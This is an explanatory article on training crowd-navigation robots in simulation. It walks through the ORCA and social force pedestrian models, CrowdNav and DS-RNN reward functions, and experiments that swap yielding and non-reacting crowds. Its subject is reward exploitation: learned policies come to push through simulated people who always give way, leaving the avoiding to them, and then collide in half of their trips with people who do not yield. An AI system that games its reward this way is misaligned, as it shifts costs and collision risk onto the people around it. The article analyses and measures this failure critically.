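# Robot navigation policies that exploit simulated pedestrians who ignore the robot or always give way

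## How do simulated pedestrians decide when to give way?

Crowd navigation is the task of getting a robot, such as a delivery robot on a pavement or a guide robot in a museum, through a space where people are walking. Since the late 2010s, many research groups have trained robots for this in simulation. A robot makes thousands of trips through a crowd of simulated pedestrians and gradually learns whatever behaviour earns the best score. The pedestrians follow a fixed rule for walking and avoiding collisions, and the programmer chooses whether they step aside for the robot whenever a collision threatens or walk on as if it were not there. Real people do neither consistently, and a robot trained with only one kind of simulated pedestrian can come to depend on how that kind behaves.

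The assumption that people ignore the robot is older than the training methods. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) describes RHINO and MINERVA, two robots that guided museum visitors in Bonn in 1997 and Washington in 1998. Their planning software treated visitors as moving obstacles that would not respond to the robot. That was good enough to avoid collisions, but robots of this type tend to block people's paths. They also fall into the "reciprocal dance", in which the robot fails to predict a person's movement, its own movement surprises the person, and the two sidestep back and forth.

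Robots that learn to navigate are trained with simulated people because training takes a great many encounters and early attempts go badly. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* that arranging those encounters with real people is expensive, risky and often ethically doubtful. Somebody therefore has to specify when the simulated people give way.

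### The task as a learning problem

*Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced CrowdNav, a simulator for this task. *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2020) adapted it. Each person is a disc on a plane. In CrowdNav, people start at random points on a circle with a radius of 4 metres and head for the opposite side, so their paths all cross near the middle. The robot must get through the same space to reach its own goal.

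The robot is trained by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error from a numerical score instead of instructions. The state is the information available at one moment. In CrowdNav, it consists of every person's position, velocity and radius, together with the robot's own goal and preferred speed, but not people's goals. The action is what the robot does next, which in CrowdNav means picking a velocity for the next short time step from 80 options (five speeds in each of sixteen directions). The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, and it is the only thing that training changes.

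An episode is one trip, which ends when the robot reaches its goal, touches someone or runs out of time. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, 2025) sets the time limit at 30 seconds. The success rate is the share of test episodes in which the robot reaches its goal, the collision rate is the share in which it touches someone, and the rest are timeouts.

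CrowdNav's reward is a score of +1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision. If the gap between the robot and the nearest person falls below 0.2 metres, the reward for that step is −0.1 + d/2, where d is the gap in metres, so the penalty shrinks from 0.1 at contact to zero at 0.2 metres. All other steps score zero.

Time affects the robot's total reward only through discounting. With a preferred speed of 1 metre per second, CrowdNav multiplies a reward by 0.9 for every second the robot takes to earn it. Reaching the goal is worth about 0.35 after 10 seconds and about 0.28 after 12, so a robot that waits two seconds for people to pass loses almost a fifth of that reward. The discounted total is called the return, and a state's value is the average return a policy would earn from that state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

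Chen and colleagues first trained their network to imitate 3,000 episodes in which a hand-written avoidance rule steered the robot. The network then learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, picking a random action half the time at first and a tenth of the time later.

The simulated people are part of the environment, much as gravity is for a walking robot. The policy receives their positions and velocities but not the rule that moves them. Over thousands of episodes, it still adapts to any regularities in their motion, including how they respond to the robot.

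### ORCA: each party makes half the correction

CrowdNav's people follow Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), a hand-written rule that van den Berg, Guy, Lin and Manocha published in 2011 as *Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance*. The robot imitated the same rule in its first stage of training. At every time step, each agent (a robot or a person) applies the rule using only the positions, velocities and widths it observes in the others, without exchanging messages.

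Take a robot with velocity v and one pedestrian with velocity w. Let p be the arrow from the robot's centre to the pedestrian's, R the sum of their two radii, and x = v − w the robot's velocity relative to the pedestrian. If neither changes velocity, the distance between their centres after t seconds is |p − t·x|, and they collide if that distance drops below R. The velocity obstacle is the set of all relative velocities that bring about a collision within some chosen time horizon T:

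VO = { x : |p − t·x| < R for some t between 0 and T }

On a plane whose axes are velocities, the velocities that lead to contact before T form a cone that opens toward the pedestrian. The angle between its two straight sides depends on the combined width of the pair and grows as the pedestrian gets closer. The tip is rounded because a very slow approach does not lead to contact before T.

If the current relative velocity x lies inside the cone, the two agents are on course to collide. ORCA then finds the point on the cone's edge nearest to x. The vector u from x to that point is the smallest change in relative velocity that avoids the collision. Its length, in metres per second, is a convenient measure of the conflict between the two agents.

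It does not matter to the geometry who supplies u. The robot could make the whole change, or the pedestrian could, or they could split it. ORCA splits it evenly. Write n for the direction that points straight out of the cone at the nearest edge point. The robot may then choose any new velocity c that satisfies

(c − (v + u/2)) · n ≥ 0

and the pedestrian any new velocity d that satisfies

(d − (w − u/2)) · (−n) ≥ 0

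Each condition permits a half-plane of velocities, those on one side of a line. Adding the two conditions gives (c − d − (x + u)) · n ≥ 0, which means the new relative velocity c − d lies on or beyond the line along the cone's edge. Because the cone is convex (it has no inward dents), anything beyond that line is outside the cone, so the two agents will not collide before T.

An agent has one half-plane of allowed velocities for each neighbour. Among the velocities that lie in every half-plane and stay under its maximum speed, it picks the one closest to its preferred velocity, which is straight to the goal at a comfortable speed. In a tight crowd the half-planes may have no point in common, and the agent then takes the velocity that violates them by the smallest margin.

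The halving assumes reciprocity, meaning that the other agent will do its share of the avoiding. If both agents made the full change u, each would find at the next step that it had swerved more than necessary, both would swing back, and the conflict would return. Halving removes this wobble, but the guarantee now holds only if both agents follow the rule.

### The social force model: nearness pushes people apart

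The other common rule comes from physics. In *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (1995), Helbing and Molnár proposed that pedestrians move as if forces acted on them. These social forces represent a person's motivation to speed up, slow down or turn, rather than physical pushes.

The first term drives a pedestrian towards the goal. If v₀ is the speed the person wants, e the direction of the goal and v the actual velocity, the driving term is

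(v₀·e − v) / τ

where τ is the time the person takes to recover the desired velocity after a disturbance. Helbing and Molnár used half a second, and noted that smaller values make the pedestrians more aggressive. For the desired speeds they drew from a bell curve with a mean of 1.34 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.26.

The second term repels. Each other person creates a potential that falls off exponentially,

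V(b) = V₀ · exp(−b/σ)

with V₀ = 2.1 m²/s² and σ = 0.3 m, and the pedestrian feels a force down its slope, away from the other person. The quantity b is a kind of distance, half the short axis of an ellipse that stretches in the direction the other person is walking. People therefore keep further away from someone's path than from their back. Events outside a 200-degree field of view count half as much. Walls repel in a similar way, friends or shop windows can attract, and the total force is the plain sum of all the terms, plus a random fluctuation that the model allows for accidental deviations and for ties, such as whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right.

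With these values, when someone walks straight at a pedestrian at 1 metre per second, the repulsion is negligible at a distance of 4 metres (about 0.0006 m/s²) but reaches about 0.23 m/s² at 2.5 metres. Since the driving term pulls the other way, the pedestrian settles at about 0.11 metres per second below the desired speed. In an exactly head-on approach, the force points straight backwards, so it slows the pedestrian without turning them. They sidestep only if there is a slight offset or a random nudge.

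The model is simple but reproduces some behaviors of real crowds. Helbing and Molnár's simulated pedestrians sorted themselves into lanes by direction of travel on a busy walkway, and two groups at a narrow door took turns passing through.

Pedestrians simulated with ORCA react as soon as they predict a collision within a set time horizon, while those in the social force model respond only faintly until others are close. Social force pedestrians also respond to the full repulsion whether or not the other person moves, instead of taking half the responsibility for avoiding a collision as in ORCA. Researchers use both kinds of model to train robots, and *A Comparative Study of Human Motion Models in Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2025) sets out to compare them for that purpose.

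### Whether the robot is on the list of neighbours

For each simulated person, both rules start from a list of nearby agents. Each agent on the list adds one half-plane (in ORCA) or one repulsive term (in the social force model). The list includes the robot only if the programmer puts it there.

Whether simulated pedestrians react to the robot depends on whether their avoidance rule includes it. In the visible setting, the rule takes the robot into account just as it would another person. In the invisible setting, pedestrians still avoid one another but do not react to the robot, and may walk straight into it. Chen and colleagues used the invisible setting as a clean test of whether a robot can anticipate people's movements without influencing them, but considered the visible setting closer to reality, where robot and people affect each other. Liu and colleagues trained in the invisible setting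 to stop their robot from learning to force everyone else to yield, and listed its difference from reality among the limitations of their work.

The two settings in CrowdNav differ in more than one variable. For the invisible tests, Chen and colleagues also removed the reward's penalty for coming uncomfortably close to pedestrians, so the robot is penalized for a collision but not for a near miss.

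A visible ORCA pedestrian is a simulated person who always yields, moving aside whenever a collision threatens, whatever the robot does. The rule doesn't account for irritation, distraction or refusal to give way. It also has no memory, so the pedestrian yields in the same way to a robot that has already cut in five times.

The simulated people in CrowdNav vary in how they walk, but not in whether they react to the robot. Chen and colleagues draw the parameters of each person's ORCA rule at random from a bell curve, and Liu and colleagues randomize each person's maximum speed and radius. These numbers affect how fast a person walks, how much room they take up, and how early or widely they swerve. Whether they react to the robot depends on the list of agents the ORCA rule takes into account, which is the same for everyone in the crowd.

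Jiang and colleagues make the same distinction between open-loop human models, whose actions do not depend on what the robot does, and interactive ones, which adapt to it. A simulated pedestrian who replays a recording is open-loop. In the simulator of *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026), people follow the paths that real pedestrians took in video footage, even when the robot is in their way. The paper also includes a reactive variant for comparison, in which a social force model pulls each person towards the recorded path and pushes them away from the robot and other people.

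In the social force model, pedestrians can also react to the robot to varying degrees. The model adds up repulsive forces, so the robot can have its own force with its own strength and range. *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes extended versions that separate the forces between people from the forces between people and robots. Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024), in *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*, added such a robot force and estimated its parameters from recorded pedestrian trajectories, which gives a measure of how strongly people react. Standard ORCA doesn't allow this variation, because a pedestrian either does half of the avoiding or leaves the neighbour out of its calculation.

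### One head-on encounter, with numbers

A robot and a pedestrian are 4 metres apart and move straight at each other at 1 metre per second each. Both have a radius of 0.3 metres, so R is 0.6 metres. Their relative velocity is 2 metres per second, and they will touch after 1.7 seconds if neither changes velocity. Each side of the velocity obstacle makes an angle with the line between the agents, and the sine of that angle is 0.6/4 = 0.15. The vector u therefore has a length of 2 × 0.15 = 0.30 metres per second and points almost entirely sideways. An exactly head-on meeting is a tie between left and right, and in this example both agents break it by moving to their own right.

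Suppose first that both sides avoid each other, as happens when an ORCA robot moves in the visible setting. The robot and the pedestrian each change velocity by 0.15 metres per second, in opposite directions. Each drifts to its own right at about 0.15 metres per second and slows by only 0.02. Their relative velocity changes by the full 0.30, so their centres pass exactly 0.60 metres apart and they do not collide.

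In the invisible setting, the same ORCA robot makes its half of the correction, 0.15, but the pedestrian makes none because it does not take the robot into account, so half of the conflict remains. If the robot keeps to its new velocity, their centres would pass only 0.30 metres apart, less than the 0.60 metres they need to avoid a collision.

The robot decides again at the next step and makes half of the remaining correction. With enough time and a single pedestrian, this might prevent a collision. In a crowd there is less time, because people turn aside for one another and come into conflict with the robot at short range. Chen and colleagues attribute their ORCA robot's collisions to the broken assumption of reciprocity. The robot collided in 57% of test episodes where pedestrians could not see it and in none where they could.

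In the remaining case, only the pedestrian avoids. The pedestrian can see the robot, but the robot does not follow ORCA and holds its course at full speed. The pedestrian makes the usual half correction of 0.15, wrongly assuming that the robot is doing the same. At the next step a conflict of 0.15 remains, and the pedestrian removes half of that, then half of the remainder, and so on. If both positions are held fixed, the pedestrian alone has removed about 94% of the conflict after four steps.

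Holding the positions fixed is a simplification. In a real simulation, the two agents move closer between decisions, which widens the cone and brings back some of the conflict. The table shows both versions. In the one with moving agents, decisions occur every quarter of a second, and the conflict is measured a quarter-second after each correction.

| Corrections by the pedestrian | Conflict left, positions fixed (m/s) | Conflict left, both moving (m/s) |
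|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.04 |

With both moving, about 87% of the conflict has gone after one second instead of 94%. They are then roughly 2 metres apart, and the remaining conflict is a graze that a few centimetres of extra margin on either radius would prevent. The robot has not changed its velocity. The pedestrian's rule has no step for detecting this, since each new calculation starts from the current positions and velocities and again assumes that the other party will do half of the avoiding.

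### The freezing robot problem

The freezing robot problem occurs when a planner in a dense crowd classifies every path as unsafe and the robot stops. Stopping is usually a mistake, because a path through the crowd generally exists.

One cause of freezing is that many planners forecast each person's movement separately. The forecasts grow less certain the further ahead they reach, and before long the regions where somebody might be cover the whole floor. Even with everybody's exact future path, a robot could still freeze if its planner has no model of cooperation between people and robot, according to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018). People get through a dense crowd because others shift a little to let them. A planner that rules this out searches for a gap that is already open, and there may not be one. Mavrogiannis and colleagues credit Trautman and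 co-authors with the practical remedy of letting the robot expect people to cooperate.

How well a robot can avoid freezing without cooperation from pedestrians depends on crowd density. *Frozone* (2020) presents a method for crowds of up to about one person per square metre that assumes no cooperation and steers the robot away from areas where it is likely to get stuck. It aims to make freezing rarer, and concedes that beyond a certain density avoiding it completely is hard unless people help. Robots can also have trouble in sparser crowds. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one experiment in which performance fell by a factor of three at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots did not stop until 0.55. It proposes widening the definition of freezing to include robots that creep when they could go faster and robots that merge into foot traffic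 too fast. Mavrogiannis and colleagues argue that even a single person at close range is enough to cause trouble, because a robot that doesn't account for how that person will respond may swerve wildly or stop for no reason.

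## Why does training reward a robot for pushing through people who always yield?

A planner that assumes pedestrians won't cooperate may freeze in a dense crowd. A robot trained among pedestrians who always yield has the opposite problem. It gets cooperation whenever it needs it, because no simulated person ever refuses to move, and it is not penalized for relying on this, because the reward ignores how the robot affects other people's trips.

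### What the rewards count and leave out

The reward functions from CrowdNav and DS-RNN, the network that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, recur in this literature. In the table, d is the gap in metres between the robot and the nearest person.

| What happens in a step | CrowdNav | DS-RNN |
|---|---|---|
| The robot reaches its goal | +1 | +10 |
| The robot collides with someone | −0.25 | −20 |
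| The robot comes too close | −0.1 + d/2 if d is below 0.2 | a penalty that grows as d shrinks below 0.25 |
| The robot gets nearer to its goal | 0 | +2 per metre (negative if it moves away) |
| A person swerves, stops or turns back for the robot | 0 | 0 |

In CrowdNav, the collision penalty is a quarter of the reward for reaching the goal, while in DS-RNN it is twice the goal reward. DS-RNN also rewards progress toward the goal so heavily that a robot starting 8 metres away collects about 16 points on the way, more than it gets for arriving.

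The last row matters most. If the robot drives at full speed towards someone who jumps half a metre aside, and the gap never falls below the comfort limit, the robot gets the same score as it would in an empty room. Neither function includes the person's lost time or longer path.

The simulator could supply that information. In the code for *Relational Graph Learning for Crowd Navigation* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020), a successor to CrowdNav, the test script reports the average time the simulated people took to reach their own goals on trips in which they could see the robot. The reward does not use this measurement.

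Later papers kept all or some of these rewards and penalties. Zhou and colleagues used CrowdNav's function unchanged in 2025. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept DS-RNN's +10 and −20 but raised the progress reward to 4 points per metre. It set the closeness penalty at 10(d − 0.25) and subtracted 0.025 at every step to discourage delay. Its function doesn't penalize the robot for a pedestrian's detour either.

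### Pushing on or waiting

A simplified encounter gives a rough estimate of how strongly these numbers favour pushing. The calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of the papers.

A robot is on a collision course with one person, and its goal lies just beyond them. It can hold its course, in which case the person steps aside with probability q and the two collide otherwise. Or it can stop for 2.5 seconds until the way is clear, which always works. For now, leave out the progress and closeness terms. Let G be the reward for the goal, C the size of the collision penalty, and D the fraction of the goal reward that survives the discounting during the wait. The two choices are then worth

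push: q·G − (1 − q)·C

wait: D·G

and pushing is the better choice if

q > (D·G + C) / (G + C)

CrowdNav discounts reward by a factor of 0.9 per second, so waiting 2.5 seconds is worth D = 0.9^2.5 ≈ 0.768. Pushing through has a higher expected return if q, the probability that the person yields, exceeds about 0.81.

Liu and colleagues don't give a discount or a step length for DS-RNN, so both have to be assumed. A discount of 0.99 per step is common with the same training algorithm. *Learning a Group-Aware Policy for Robot Navigation* (2020), which used the CrowdNav simulator, and *Crowd-Aware Robot Navigation for Pedestrians with Multiple Collision Avoidance Strategies* (2021) both set the discount to 0.99. With steps of 0.25 seconds, as in Chen, Hu and colleagues' code, the wait lasts ten steps and D is 0.904. Waiting is then worth 9.04 points, and pushing is worth more if q exceeds about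 0.97.

In terms of collision risk, a robot maximising DS-RNN's reward in this encounter would accept up to one collision in about 31 attempts, while one maximising CrowdNav's would accept up to one in five or six. Penalties and discounting contribute about equally to the difference. If CrowdNav used either DS-RNN's discount or DS-RNN's ratio of collision penalty to goal reward, the robot would need about a 0.92 chance of avoiding a collision before pushing through was worthwhile.

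The length of the wait also matters.

| Time lost by waiting | Collision risk worth taking, DS-RNN | Collision risk worth taking, CrowdNav |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| 1 s | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| 2.5 s | 3.2% | 18.5% |
| 5 s | 6.1% | 32.8% |

In the head-on encounter worked through earlier, the robot's fair share of the avoiding was a slight drift to one side that slowed it by 0.02 metres per second. That delays the robot by a fraction of a second, so it gains little by refusing to give way. It gains more by refusing at a crossing or in a stream of people, where giving way means stopping for several seconds.

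Restoring the omitted terms lowers the threshold somewhat. The progress reward makes waiting a little less attractive overall, because waiting delays that reward too, although a collision forfeits it. With four metres left after the encounter, DS-RNN's threshold falls to about 0.96. Shen and colleagues' penalty for every step has a similar effect. If their discount is also 0.99, the threshold in the original encounter is again about 0.96.

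The closeness penalty discourages pushing through, and it can be substantial. If the robot and a person pass head-on at 1 metre per second each and their edges just graze, CrowdNav's published formula subtracts a total of 0.22 to 0.25, depending on how the quarter-second steps fall. That is about the same as the 0.23 the robot saves by not waiting 2.5 seconds. With a gap of 10 centimetres the penalty drops to about 0.10, and from 20 centimetres it is zero. An ORCA pedestrian aims only to avoid contact, so a robot that leaves all the avoiding to the pedestrian would pass very close and be penalised. The robot therefore probably scores best by letting the pedestrian do most of the avoiding and adding the last 10 or 20 centimetres of clearance itself.

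How much the closeness penalty restrains the robot depends on how it is coded. Chen, Hu and colleagues multiply the penalty by the length of the time step, which cuts it to a quarter. Grazing someone then lowers the reward by about 0.06, much less than waiting does.

A penalty that applies whether or not the person moves would change this calculation more. *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2022) keeps DS-RNN's reward values of 10, −20 and 2 per metre but adds a penalty for entering the places where a prediction model places people in the next few steps. The penalty is 10 points for a position one step ahead and halves with each further step. Under the assumptions above, pushing saves 0.96 points, but cutting across a predicted position up to four steps ahead loses at least 1.25, so waiting would score higher even if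 the person were certain to yield. This protection depends on the prediction model, though, because one trained on pedestrians who always yield could forecast that the person will be out of the way.

### Why more training does not teach caution

When every simulated person steps aside, q is 1 and the expected collision penalty, (1 − q)·C, is zero. Pushing then earns 10 points under DS-RNN's reward, while waiting earns 9.04. Under CrowdNav's reward, pushing earns 1 and waiting earns 0.77. A larger collision penalty, such as −2,000 instead of DS-RNN's −20, would not change these scores because pushing never causes a collision.

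Training adjusts a network until its estimates match the returns that followed in simulation. The robot doesn't calculate q, but q affects those estimates through how often encounters went well. Suppose the robot is 2 metres from someone and they are moving straight towards each other. In the training data, the person always turns aside and the robot reaches its goal a few seconds later, so the network learns to give that state a high value. If the person is looking at a phone, the state contains the same positions, velocities and radii, so the network assigns it the same value.

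Random exploration doesn't help either. The random actions in CrowdNav's training include stopping and stepping aside, but the robot learns that these slow it down. Only the robot's actions are randomized, so the pedestrians never depart from their rule.

CrowdNav's training procedure gives the robot a further advantage. The robot chooses an action by comparing the states that its 80 options would lead to. Earlier methods predicted people's next positions by extending their current motion in a straight line. Chen and colleagues took the true next state from the simulator during training, so the robot's comparison already accounts for how the avoidance rule will make people move. A real robot has to use a prediction, which may be wrong.

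A robot trained among pedestrians who can see it has some collisions to learn from. The learned policies that Chen and colleagues tested in the visible setting collided in 0 to 3% of episodes. A collision can happen when an ORCA pedestrian is hemmed in by neighbours or has only a fraction of a second to react. The robot can learn from such cases to give people enough time and room to get out of its way, but it never encounters someone who could move aside and doesn't.

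Running more episodes only makes the wrong conclusion, that people always yield, look better supported. If a robot met 10,000 randomly sampled real people and none refused to yield, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of people refuse. But the simulated encounters are all runs of one rule, so they don't show how often real people refuse.

Realistic pedestrians would not remove the incentive entirely. If 99 in 100 real people stepped aside for a robot, a robot with an accurate estimate of that rate would still push on under both rewards when the alternative was to wait 2.5 seconds, and neither reward would penalize it for the detours. Without that penalty, the policy is rude even when everyone yields, and training it without people who refuse to yield also leads to collisions when it meets someone who does not move.

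### Starting from a demonstrator that expects reciprocity

Before it starts learning by trial and error, CrowdNav's network trains on 3,000 ORCA demonstrations, going through the full set 50 times. Because the network estimates values, it mainly learns how good each situation is. In Chen, Hu and colleagues' code, which uses 2,000 episodes, the training target for a state is the discounted reward that the ORCA robot collected from then on.

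In the visible setting, the pedestrians follow the same ORCA rule as the robot, and the robot never collided in Chen and colleagues' tests. If the demonstrations come from that setting, the network starts out with thousands of examples of conflicts that ended safely and almost none that ended in a collision. It will assign a collision course almost as high a value as a clear path.

Two choices in Chen, Hu and colleagues' code could strengthen this effect. The ORCA demonstrator keeps an extra safety margin of 0.15 metres when people can't see the robot but none when they can, so demonstrations with a visible robot leave no spare room if people fail to do their half of the avoiding. The code also stores only trips that end at the goal or in a collision, so the training data leaves out any trip where the robot stops in front of a crowd and waits until time runs out.

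The demonstrator, ORCA, may teach the robot to expect others to do their part in avoiding collisions. ORCA does its own half of the avoiding, so it does not demonstrate pushing. Chen and colleagues describe its behaviour among people who can see it as short-sighted and conservative. It took 12.29 seconds on average to reach the goal, against 10.59 for their best network. The robot would learn to rely on others for nearly all of the avoiding later, during trial and error, when it can do less than its half and find that the pedestrian makes up most of the difference.

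Liu and colleagues criticise starting training this way, arguing that a network that begins with ORCA demonstrations inherits ORCA's drawbacks, including its failures when the other side doesn't reciprocate. They trained DS-RNN without demonstrations, and it outperformed both ORCA and the earlier learned policies. The comparison is weak evidence for their criticism because DS-RNN also has a different network and learning algorithm. Isolating the effect would require training the same network with and without the demonstrations.

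Training without the demonstrations would not remove the incentive to push, because a robot that learns from scratch among pedestrians who always yield faces the same q of 1.

### Signs of pushing in published results

The calculations show what a perfect learner would do. Whether actual networks, which learn imperfectly, find and use this strategy has to be measured. Liu and colleagues say they hid the robot because of the risk of an "extremely aggressive policy", but this is their reason for a design choice, not a measured result.

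Chen and colleagues' results show no clear sign of such a policy. If their best network had learned to push through people who yield, it should have been faster among people who could see it. It took 10.59 seconds among them and 10.46 seconds among people who couldn't see it, and it spent 3% of its time within 0.2 metres of someone. These figures don't rule out pushing, because the closeness penalty applied only when people could see the robot, which may have slowed it, and none of the published measures records how far pedestrians had to move.

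CADRL, an earlier learned policy that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, gives a better idea of how much the simulated people contribute. It considers only one person at a time. It collided in 22% of episodes when people ignored it and in 3% when they could see it, while its average time to the goal barely changed (10.80 and 10.82 seconds). The closeness penalty may explain part of the drop, but much of the rest probably comes from pedestrians stepping out of the way of a robot that has overlooked them. The robot is not penalized for mistakes that the crowd corrects, so training does not discourage them.

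CADRL also shows why aggressive driving alone is poor evidence of exploitation. Chen and colleagues illustrate a test in which it passed closely and aggressively through a group of people who did not react to it at all. A robot may cut people off because it relies on them to yield, or because it fails to recognize the danger. Distinguishing these causes requires testing the same policy while changing how people respond.

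## What happens when a robot trained among yielding people meets people who ignore it?

The robot collides far more often. In the most direct experiment so far, policies trained among yielding people collided in half of their trips once the simulated people stopped reacting to the robot, compared with fewer than one trip in a hundred in the kind of crowd they had trained in. CrowdNav had offered both kinds of crowd since 2018, and its published results show how easily the usual tests miss the problem.

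### CrowdNav's two tests

Chen and colleagues ran 500 random circle crossings with people who could see the robot and 500 with people who could not. They compared ORCA with four trained networks: CADRL, LSTM-RL, and two of their own designs, SARL and LM-SARL. LSTM-RL feeds data on each person into a network with a memory, starting with the person furthest away. SARL learns how much weight to give each person, and LM-SARL adds a small map of who is walking near whom.

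These are the results when people ignored the robot:

| Planner | Success | Collision | Time to goal (s) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 43% | 57% | 10.86 | 0.054 |
| CADRL | 78% | 22% | 10.80 | 0.222 |
| LSTM-RL | 95% | 3% | 11.82 | 0.279 |
| SARL | 100% | 0% | 10.55 | 0.338 |
| LM-SARL | 100% | 0% | 10.46 | 0.342 |

And these are the results when people could see it:

| Planner | Success | Collision | Time to goal (s) | Time within 0.2 m of someone | Average return |
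|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 99% | 0% | 12.29 | 0% | 0.284 |
| CADRL | 94% | 3% | 10.82 | 10% | 0.291 |
| LSTM-RL | 98% | 2% | 11.29 | 5% | 0.299 |
| SARL | 99% | 1% | 10.58 | 2% | 0.332 |
| LM-SARL | 100% | 0% | 10.59 | 3% | 0.334 |

ORCA comes closest to showing what happens when a planner that assumes cooperation doesn't get it. Its rule is the same in both tests, except that Chen and colleagues added 0.1 metres to the radius in the visible test to keep the robot at a comfortable distance. But ORCA's designers wrote reciprocity into the rule, so its failure can't show whether a network learns the same assumption from its training crowd.

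The planners' success rates are much closer together in the second table, ranging from 94% to 100%, compared with 43% to 100% in the first. The difference between 98% and 99% is five trips out of 500, and a planner that succeeds in 495 of 500 trips could plausibly have a true success rate from 97.7% to 99.6%. Only CADRL's success rate is clearly different from all the others.

Yielding pedestrians correct many of a poor planner's mistakes. *A Hybrid Approach to Indoor Social Navigation* (2025) describes this effect in simulated indoor scenes, where ORCA pedestrians who can see the robot never actively cause a collision with it, although the robot can still run into them.

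Because collisions are so rare, the visible test mostly ranks planners by speed. With CrowdNav's discount, a robot that always arrived after 12.29 seconds would earn a reward of 0.27, and one that always arrived after 10.59 seconds would earn 0.33. These are close to the average rewards of 0.284 for ORCA and 0.334 for LM-SARL. A policy that pushed through people would therefore rank higher unless it passed too close to them.

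LM-SARL's perfect success rate in both tables probably doesn't show that one policy can handle both crowds. Chen and colleagues changed the reward between the two settings, which suggests that they trained a separate network for each, so the one that never hit people who ignored it had probably trained among such people. They report no result for a network trained with one crowd and tested with the other.

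### Swapping the crowds

In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025), Yao, Zhang and colleagues trained the same method once among simulated people who avoid the robot and once among simulated people who ignore it, then tested each version in both crowds. An earlier preprint from the same group, *SoNIC* (2024), describes the simulator more fully but contains identical figures, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

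The crowd is larger and less predictable than in the 2018 circle crossing. Twenty people walk in a 12-by-12-metre area, with top speeds between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second. Every five steps, each person has a 50% chance of changing goal. The robot has 50 seconds to travel between 8 and 12 metres, at up to 1 metre per second.

#### The method

Yao and colleagues designed their method for crowds that behave differently from the training crowd. A separate prediction network forecasts each person's position over the next five steps. The method then keeps a running estimate, δ, of how wrong those forecasts are, using a technique called adaptive conformal inference. After each step it checks whether the person ended up within δ of the forecast position:

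if not, δ increases by 0.9γ

if so, δ decreases by 0.1γ

The constant γ sets how fast the estimate moves. With γ = 0.1, which is one of the values that Yao and colleagues used, a miss adds 9 centimetres and a hit removes 1. The increases and decreases balance when one forecast in ten misses, so a circle of radius δ should contain the person about 90% of the time. Yao and colleagues measured between 90.2% and 92.3%, depending on how far ahead the forecast reached. (The full method runs three such estimates with different values of γ and favours the ones that have recently worked best.)

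The robot receives these error estimates along with the forecasts. Training also limits how far the robot may intrude on people's space. The robot intrudes if the gap to someone falls below 0.25 metres, or if it gets within δ of touching the place where the forecast puts that person one or two steps ahead. The training algorithm maximizes

reward − λ · (total intrusion)

and raises λ whenever the average intrusion per trip exceeds a preset limit. The rewards for the goal, collisions and progress are the same as DS-RNN's.

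#### The results

Yao and colleagues trained three networks in each training crowd, using different random seeds. They then tested every network in both crowds, with 250 trips under each of five test seeds, or 3,750 trips for each combination of training and test crowd. The ± figures are standard deviations across the three networks.

| Training crowd | Test crowd | Success | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
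| Avoids the robot | Avoids the robot | 99.07 ± 0.76% | 0.93 ± 0.76% |
| Avoids the robot | Ignores the robot | 50.48 ± 0.49% | 49.52 ± 0.49% |
| Ignores the robot | Ignores the robot | 96.93 ± 0.68% | 2.93 ± 0.61% |
| Ignores the robot | Avoids the robot | 99.92 ± 0.14% | 0.08 ± 0.14% |

In the crowd that ignored the robot, policies trained among yielding people collided 17 times as often as policies trained in that crowd. The three networks differed by only about half a percentage point, so one unlucky training run can't explain the result. The success and collision rates add up to 100%, so the robot never froze or wandered until time ran out when people stopped making room.

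The two kinds of policy differ by less than one percentage point among people who yield, but by 46 points among people who don't. A developer who tested only in the training crowd would have had no warning of the larger gap.

The trained policy collided in half of its trips, a poor result even for a planner with the wrong assumptions. Yao and colleagues also ran several other planners in the crowd that ignores the robot, and all of them collided less often. ORCA collided in 27.5% of trips and a planner based on numerical optimization in 25.5%. ORCA does half of the avoiding itself, so its lower collision rate fits the earlier argument that training teaches a robot to leave most of the avoiding to others.

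The policies trained in the yielding crowd had still learned something about avoiding people. As a rough comparison, suppose a robot drives 10 metres in a straight line and ignores everyone. The robot is 0.4 metres wide and the average person 0.8, so it would touch anyone whose centre lay within 0.6 metres of its path, a strip of 12 square metres. With 20 people in 144 square metres, the strip contains 1.67 people on average. If they stood at random places, it would be empty in only about 19% of trips (e^−1.67), so the robot would hit someone in about four trips out of five, and probably more, since people also walk into its path. The trained policies did better than that, but much worse than their 99% success rate suggested.

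#### How large the effect is

Yao and colleagues also removed parts of their method and changed the test crowd in other ways, but the people in it always ignored the robot. Their standard policy, trained among people who ignored it, succeeded in 96.93% of trips. The table shows how each change affected that rate.

| Change | Success | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No error estimates and no intrusion limit | 92.67% | −4.3 |
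| People walk in tight groups during the test | 94.13% | −2.8 |
| One person in five hurries at up to 2 m/s during the test | 87.17% | −9.8 |
| Training among people who avoid the robot | 50.48% | −46.5 |

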